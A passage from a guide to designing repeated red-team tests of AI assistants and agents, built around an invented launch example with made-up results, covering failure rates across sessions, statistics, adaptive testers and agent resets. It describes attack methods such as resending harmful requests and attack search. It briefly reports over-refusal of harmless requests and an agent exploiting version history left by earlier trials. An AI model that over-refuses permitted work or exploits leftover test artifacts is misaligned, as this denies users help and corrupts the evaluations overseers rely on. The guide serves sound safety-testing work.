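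The equation applies to single responses, so a tester can't use it to correct ASR@100 with the same values of t and f. That correction needs error rates for whole inputs, measured across all 100 responses to each input. It is often easier to have people read the flagged responses for each input until they confirm a failure or have read them all, and then use the random sample to estimate how many failures the judge missed.

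## How should a red team design a repeated test?

A repeated test works best in two stages. In the first, the red team tries many inputs a few times each to estimate the average failure rate and find inputs on which the model fails. In the second, it makes new attempts with a smaller set of inputs to measure how often the model fails on each. The red team should write the plan before the first attempt, because choices made after seeing results can bias the findings.

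Official guidance covers only part of how to design a repeated test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft guide to setting objectives, running a test and reporting it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from NAAIMES, an international network of government testing bodies, explicitly excludes red-team and agent tests.

The example used throughout this section, including its results, is invented. A company is about to launch a chat assistant and has to decide whether to put a second filter in front of it.

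### Start from the decision

The company worries about an attacker with ten accounts who keeps resending one harmful request in new sessions. The service blocks an account after ten suspicious requests, so N is 100. The company decides in advance to add the filter unless the upper limit on ASR@100 is below 10%. It will also report the mean failure rate for ordinary use.

Next it defines failure, using four levels of severity:

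- Level 0 is a refusal or harmless help.
- Level 1 touches on the harmful task but gives no real help with it.
- Level 2 gives partly usable help.
- Level 3 gives complete help.

Levels 2 and 3 count as failures. Level 1 counts as safe, but the team records it as a near failure to help choose inputs for stage two. Anthropic suggests testing a rule like this by checking that two experts independently reach the same verdict. The team can do this with a few dozen stored responses before the test begins.

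### Harmful inputs and harmless controls

The company draws 200 harmful requests at random from a larger pool that covers the harms it cares about. If it picked the 200 most alarming requests by hand, the average failure rate would apply only to those requests.

The test also needs harmless controls, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect safety score. The best controls resemble the harmful requests. For example, a test might pair a question about storing pesticide safely with one about poisoning someone with it. The company writes 100 controls and sends each one twice in every session condition, which adds 1,000 attempts to the main test.

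*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) shows why a red team should test harmless requests alongside harmful ones. Its tests included 500 ordinary requests, and one safety method, R2D, refused many harmful requests but often refused many more harmless ones too. Anthropic had a similar problem with web search in Claude and had to test both questions that needed a search and questions that didn't.

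A few blatantly harmful requests can help a red team check its judge and settings. Weidener and colleagues wrote 15 control prompts that had no defensive, diagnostic or therapeutic purpose, and expected a well-aligned model to refuse them at least 95% of the time. If a normally cautious model seems to answer such requests, the team should look for a fault in the judge or settings before starting the main run.

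### Copy the service, then decide what to reset

The test should use the same model version, system prompt, filters, sampling settings and memory software as the live service. Kadadekar recommends also matching the service's batch settings and low-level software. Outside teams often can't see these details, but they can test through the public product and list what they couldn't confirm.

The one deliberate difference in the example is that the company exempts the test accounts from blocking, because the choice of N already accounts for the block.

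The company tests five session conditions: a fresh session, a session with stored memories, one that follows a long harmless conversation, one in which the model has already refused the same request once, and one that contains web search results. For each of the last four, it writes ten versions of the added material and runs every input once with each version. With only one set of stored memories, for example, the company couldn't tell whether an effect came from stored memories in general or from something odd in that set.

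Before every attempt, the software opens a new session, restores the account's memory from a saved copy and loads the history for that condition. Nothing else carries over from earlier attempts.

### Fix the order, the analysis and the stopping rule

In stage one, the red team tries each input twice a day in each condition for five days, with all attempts in random order. A change to the service partway through should then affect all five conditions about equally. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that agents' scores seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because of server traffic. Anthropic hasn't measured this formally, but advises running tests at several times and on several days.

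The company writes down its analysis before the test. It will treat the input as the unit of analysis and compare each of the other four conditions with the fresh one. For each comparison, it will require a result that chance would produce less than 1.25% of the time, which is the usual 5% divided by four comparisons. People will read every flagged response and a random sample of the others.

The simplest stopping rule is to complete the planned number of attempts. Adaptive rules can save a lot of money, but they need care when failures are rare. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing once an estimate is precise enough. In nine trials with about 200 items and ten repeats each, it would have cut the number of attempts by 57% to 97% with almost no change in the scores.

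Those trials used a target interval five percentage points wide, which is too wide to tell a 1% failure rate from a 3% one. The software becomes more cautious when the measured rate falls below 1%, but none of the nine trials had a rate that low, so Pilditch tested this safeguard separately. The method also depends on the items being in random order.

Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, stop testing when no possible set of remaining results would change the decision. For instance, if the company had decided in advance to reject the assistant after three level-3 answers, it could stop at the third, though its estimate of the failure rate would be less precise than if it had finished the test.

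### Stage one: 10,000 attempts

Stage one makes ten attempts at each of the 200 inputs in each of the five conditions. These are the invented results.

| Session condition | Failures in 2,000 attempts | Failure rate | Inputs with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | 24 | 1.2% | 9 |
| Stored memories | 30 | 1.5% | 11 |
| After a long harmless conversation | 26 | 1.3% | 10 |
| After one refusal | 62 | 3.1% | 19 |
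| With search results | 28 | 1.4% | 10 |

Stage one estimates the average failure rate over the pool of requests and how that average differs between conditions. For fresh sessions, the 95% interval for the average is 0.3% to 2.1% when the calculation treats each input's ten attempts as a cluster. The stage provides much less information about any one request, since ten safe attempts rule out only failure rates above 26%.

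The model refused 70 of the 1,000 harmless controls (7%), with little difference between conditions, so its low failure rate does not come from refusing everything.

### Is it a session effect or chance?

The failure rate was 1.9 percentage points higher after a refusal than in a fresh session. To test whether chance could explain this, the company compares the two conditions input by input. Sixteen inputs failed more often after a refusal, three failed more often in fresh sessions, and 181 had the same number of failures in both. If an earlier refusal made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 3 would happen about once in 226 tests, which is rare enough to meet the threshold. The 95% interval for the difference in failure rate runs from 0.6 to 3.2 points.

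With stored memories, six inputs failed more often than in fresh sessions and four failed less often. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about three times in four, so this test shows no sign of an effect, although it could easily miss a small one.

The company also checks how the 62 failures are spread across the ten versions of the conversation with a refusal. Each version produced between four and nine. If one had produced 50, the result would mostly be about that version.

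A regression model can do the same job in a single analysis. NIST recommends generalised linear mixed models, which estimate how difficult each input is and how much of the variation comes from each source. They can be more precise than simpler methods. In this example, though, 176 of the 200 inputs never failed, so the estimates would depend heavily on the regression model's assumptions about very low failure rates.

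### Stage two: 200 new attempts on each of 40 inputs

In stage one, the model failed at least once in 50 attempts on 24 inputs and came close to failing on six others. The company takes all 30 into stage two, along with ten chosen at random from the remaining 170. Each gets 200 new attempts in fresh sessions, spread over another five days, for a total of 8,000. Stage two estimates the failure rate for each input and, if the ten random inputs are weighted to represent all 170, ASR@100 for the whole list.

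The company leaves out the stage-one results for these inputs because it chose 30 of the inputs based on those results. Suppose 100 of the requests each fail on 0.2% of attempts. In 50 attempts each, about ten of them will fail at least once by chance, and those ten will appear to fail about 2% of the time, ten times the true rate. Pooling these results with 200 new attempts per request lowers the estimate only to about 0.6%, still nearly three times the true rate. For requests that happened not to fail in stage one, the pooled estimate would be too low.

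Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. In simulations of randomised experiments, *Valuing Winners* (2026) found that using separate data for selection and estimation brought the bias close to zero but reduced the sample size.

| Result in stage one | Inputs on the list | Inputs tested in stage two | Failures in stage two | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure or near failure | 30 | 30 | 360 of 6,000 | 6.0% |
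| Neither | 170 | 10 | 2 of 2,000 | 0.1% |

The overall failure rate in stage two was 362 out of 8,000, or 4.5%, but this doesn't describe the list, because three-quarters of the inputs were there for having failed or nearly failed. Each of the ten random inputs has to stand for 17 inputs on the list. The weighted average is

(30 × 6.0% + 170 × 0.1%) / 200 = 1.0%.

This agrees well with the 1.2% from stage one. Pooling the raw counts from fresh sessions in both stages would give 3.9%.

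Stage two also shows which requests the failures came from. Four requests produced 266 of the 360 failures among the first group, so a developer could remove most of them by fixing the model's responses to those four. Fifteen of the 30 requests produced no failures in 200 attempts.

To calculate ASR@100, the company applies the standard estimate to each input's 200 stored attempts. The first group contributes about 14 requests that would fail at least once in 100 attempts. In the random group, both failures came from the same request, which has a 75% chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts. That request represents 17 requests, so it adds about 12.8 to the total. ASR@100 is therefore about 26.8/200, or 13%.

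Almost half of that estimate comes from two failures on one request. One failing input out of ten is consistent with about 3 to 69 failing inputs among the 170, which puts ASR@100 roughly between 8% and 33%. The upper limit is well above 10%, so the company adds the filter. For a more precise estimate, it should test more of the 170, because repeating the first 30 more times would barely narrow the range.

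### New inputs or more repeats?

A red team with money left can look for new inputs and wordings or repeat the ones it has. The best evidence on this trade-off comes from Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They applied five automatic attack methods to 100 harmful requests on four open models and compared how much computing it takes to improve an attack with how much it takes to draw more responses from the model.

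One step of improving an attack prompt took as much compute as generating 35 to 392 extra responses, depending on the method. Most attacks use nearly all their compute on these steps and then draw a single response. Running fewer of these steps and drawing 100 to 200 responses matched the harm of such attacks with the least compute. Drawing more responses also changed how models ranked. Under one attack, Gemma 3 1B looked safer than Llama 3.1 8B with one response per request but less safe with 50.

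Some search is still worthwhile. Sending the plain requests to Llama 3.1 8B 1,000 times each produced a harmful answer for 65% of them. Five search steps followed by 50 responses produced one for 64%, using roughly as much computation as 510 responses. After 250 steps the figure was 84%, but the computation had risen about 45-fold. The exact balance between search and repeated sampling may not carry over to large commercial models, since all four models tested had fewer than 10 billion parameters. It also may not carry over to human testers, whose time is priced differently from computation.

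A red team can make the same comparison with its own results. Suppose writing a new request takes the company as much effort as running 50 attempts, and the company then tests each new request 50 times. In stage one, 12% of requests failed at least once, so finding another failing request this way would take as much effort as about 833 attempts. Repeating requests that had shown no sign of trouble took 2,000 attempts to find one that failed. New requests are therefore the more efficient way to find failures here, at least until they stop failing so often. Repeats are still necessary for measuring ASR@100.

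Repeated runs can also help show which of several models is better. *Do Repetitions Matter?* (2025) found that using three runs instead of one reduced the standard error by only about 5%, but using two runs removed about 83% of the ranking reversals seen with single runs.

### A separate arm for adaptive testers

Both stages send requests that don't depend on earlier responses. Human testers and automatic attackers that learn from refusals need a separate arm of the test, with separate results.

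The company gives six testers 20 harmful goals and allows each tester up to 100 messages per goal. Testers succeed on an average of seven goals, with a range from three to eleven. The company should report those figures along with the hours worked. It shouldn't add the 42 successes to the failures in stages one and two, because a tester's 60th message builds on the previous 59. With only six testers, it also can't predict with much confidence how well a seventh would do.

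*CART* (2026) describes this problem in automatic testing. In 49 runs against the same target, seven models took turns as attacker and judge. An early success could lead a run towards similar attacks, so differences between runs partly reflected what had happened earlier in each one. The researchers also had every judge score one fixed set of prompts and responses. The fixed inputs in stages one and two give the company a similar basis for comparison.

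Testers may also develop attacks that work only on the goals they practised on. The company can check for this by trying the attacks on goals set aside beforehand, as CAISI did. CAISI's new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings.

Testers then need to check each success. *AdversaBench* (2026) argues that they should verify candidate failures and report how many search steps they took. The company can also resend each successful message or conversation 20 times in new sessions, to find out whether it works reliably or worked once by chance.

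### Testing agents

A hundred agent runs with 40 actions each count as 100 attempts, not 4,000. A run is unsafe if any action breaks the rule, even if the agent later reverses that action.

Resetting an agent means restoring its files, databases, inboxes, permissions and memory, as well as the conversation. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading the version history left by earlier trials. In a safety test, similar leftovers could reveal to the model that it is being tested. The test software can compare the environment with a saved copy before each run and block the run if they differ.

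The team should also check what the agent did, because its final message may be wrong. Anthropic generally advises grading the outcome rather than the exact steps, since agents often find valid solutions that the designers didn't expect. Safety tests need an exception when a step is itself harmful, such as opening a private file.

Computing limits can also affect the results. On one coding benchmark, changing only the resources available to the agent moved its success rate by six percentage points. Under the strictest limits, 5.8% of runs failed because of infrastructure errors, compared with 0.5% without limits. As with timeouts in a chat test, the team shouldn't count these failed runs as safe.

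Cost often determines the size of an agent test. Broadwater used about 1,800 tokens per chat attempt, including the judge. At that rate, the 18,000 attempts in stages one and two would take about 32 million tokens, plus more for the long conversations. If each attempt were an agent run costing $2, the same design would cost $36,000. Pilditch notes that single tasks in some agent benchmarks cost hundreds of dollars, and even at $100 per run the design would cost $1.8 million. If a team could afford only 60 runs, one for each of 60 scenarios, and every run were safe, it could rule out average failure rates above 5% but would learn almost nothing about retries.

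### What to report

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends reporting the variation between runs of each task, the worst outcomes and the spread of severity, and releasing transcripts. For a repeated safety test, a full report would include:

- the decision, the assumed attacker and the reason for choosing N
- the definition of failure, the severity scale and the source of the inputs
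- the dates, model version, system prompt, filters, sampling settings and memory, with any differences from the live service
- what the team reset before each attempt
- the number of attempts planned, completed, blocked and lost
- failures and attempts for every input in every condition, with intervals that allow for clustering
- the judge's error rates and the number of responses that people read
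- the refusal rate on harmless controls
- the most severe response and the number of failures at each level
- results from adaptive testers, with the number of testers, their hours and their message limit
- every change to the plan, with the reason for it and its effect on the results

The team should keep all transcripts. It may have to restrict access to the harmful ones.

### When to test again

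A reasonable rule is to repeat both stages whenever the model changes, and to run a smaller check after a change to the system prompt, filters, memory, sampling settings or hosting. The red team should also run the smaller check once a month to catch unannounced changes.

For the small check in the example, the company sends the 200 requests and 100 controls to the old and new versions on the same days, with five fresh attempts at each. Suppose only the new version fails on nine requests and only the old one fails on two. If the versions were equally safe, the new one would do at least this badly about 3% of the time, so the company holds the update back. It would also hold back an update that cut the failure rate from 1% to 0.2% but raised refusals of harmless requests from 7% to 30%.

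The company shouldn't retest only the requests that failed before and compare the results with the old counts. Of the 30 requests chosen for stage two, 15 had no failures in that stage, although nobody had changed the model. Some had failed earlier only by chance, and others only after a refusal. A developer who had retrained the model between the two stages might have credited the retraining with fixing all 15.

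Chen and Li study a case where the same bias makes a test stricter. A team picks the best of several models by test score, then checks whether an updated version beats it on the same questions. Luck has probably raised the chosen model's old score, so the update has to do better to pass. Chen and Li prove that reusing the old scores keeps the chance of wrongly approving an update at or below 5%, if the team fixed its update plan before seeing those scores. In the red team's case, the old results come from requests on which the model did unusually badly, so reusing them makes the update look better than it is.

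### One claim the data support, and one they don't

The company could fairly publish this statement: "From 2 to 13 November, in fresh sessions with our launch settings, the assistant gave harmful help in about 1% of attempts, averaged over 200 harmful requests. If an attacker sent each request 100 times, we estimate that between 8% and 33% of the requests would produce at least one harmful answer."

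These results would not support the claim "Our assistant stops 99% of attacks." The 1% failure rate is an average over requests repeated without changes, and the model failed far more often on a few of them. The failure rate was more than twice as high when the model had already refused once, and skilled testers achieved about a third of their goals.
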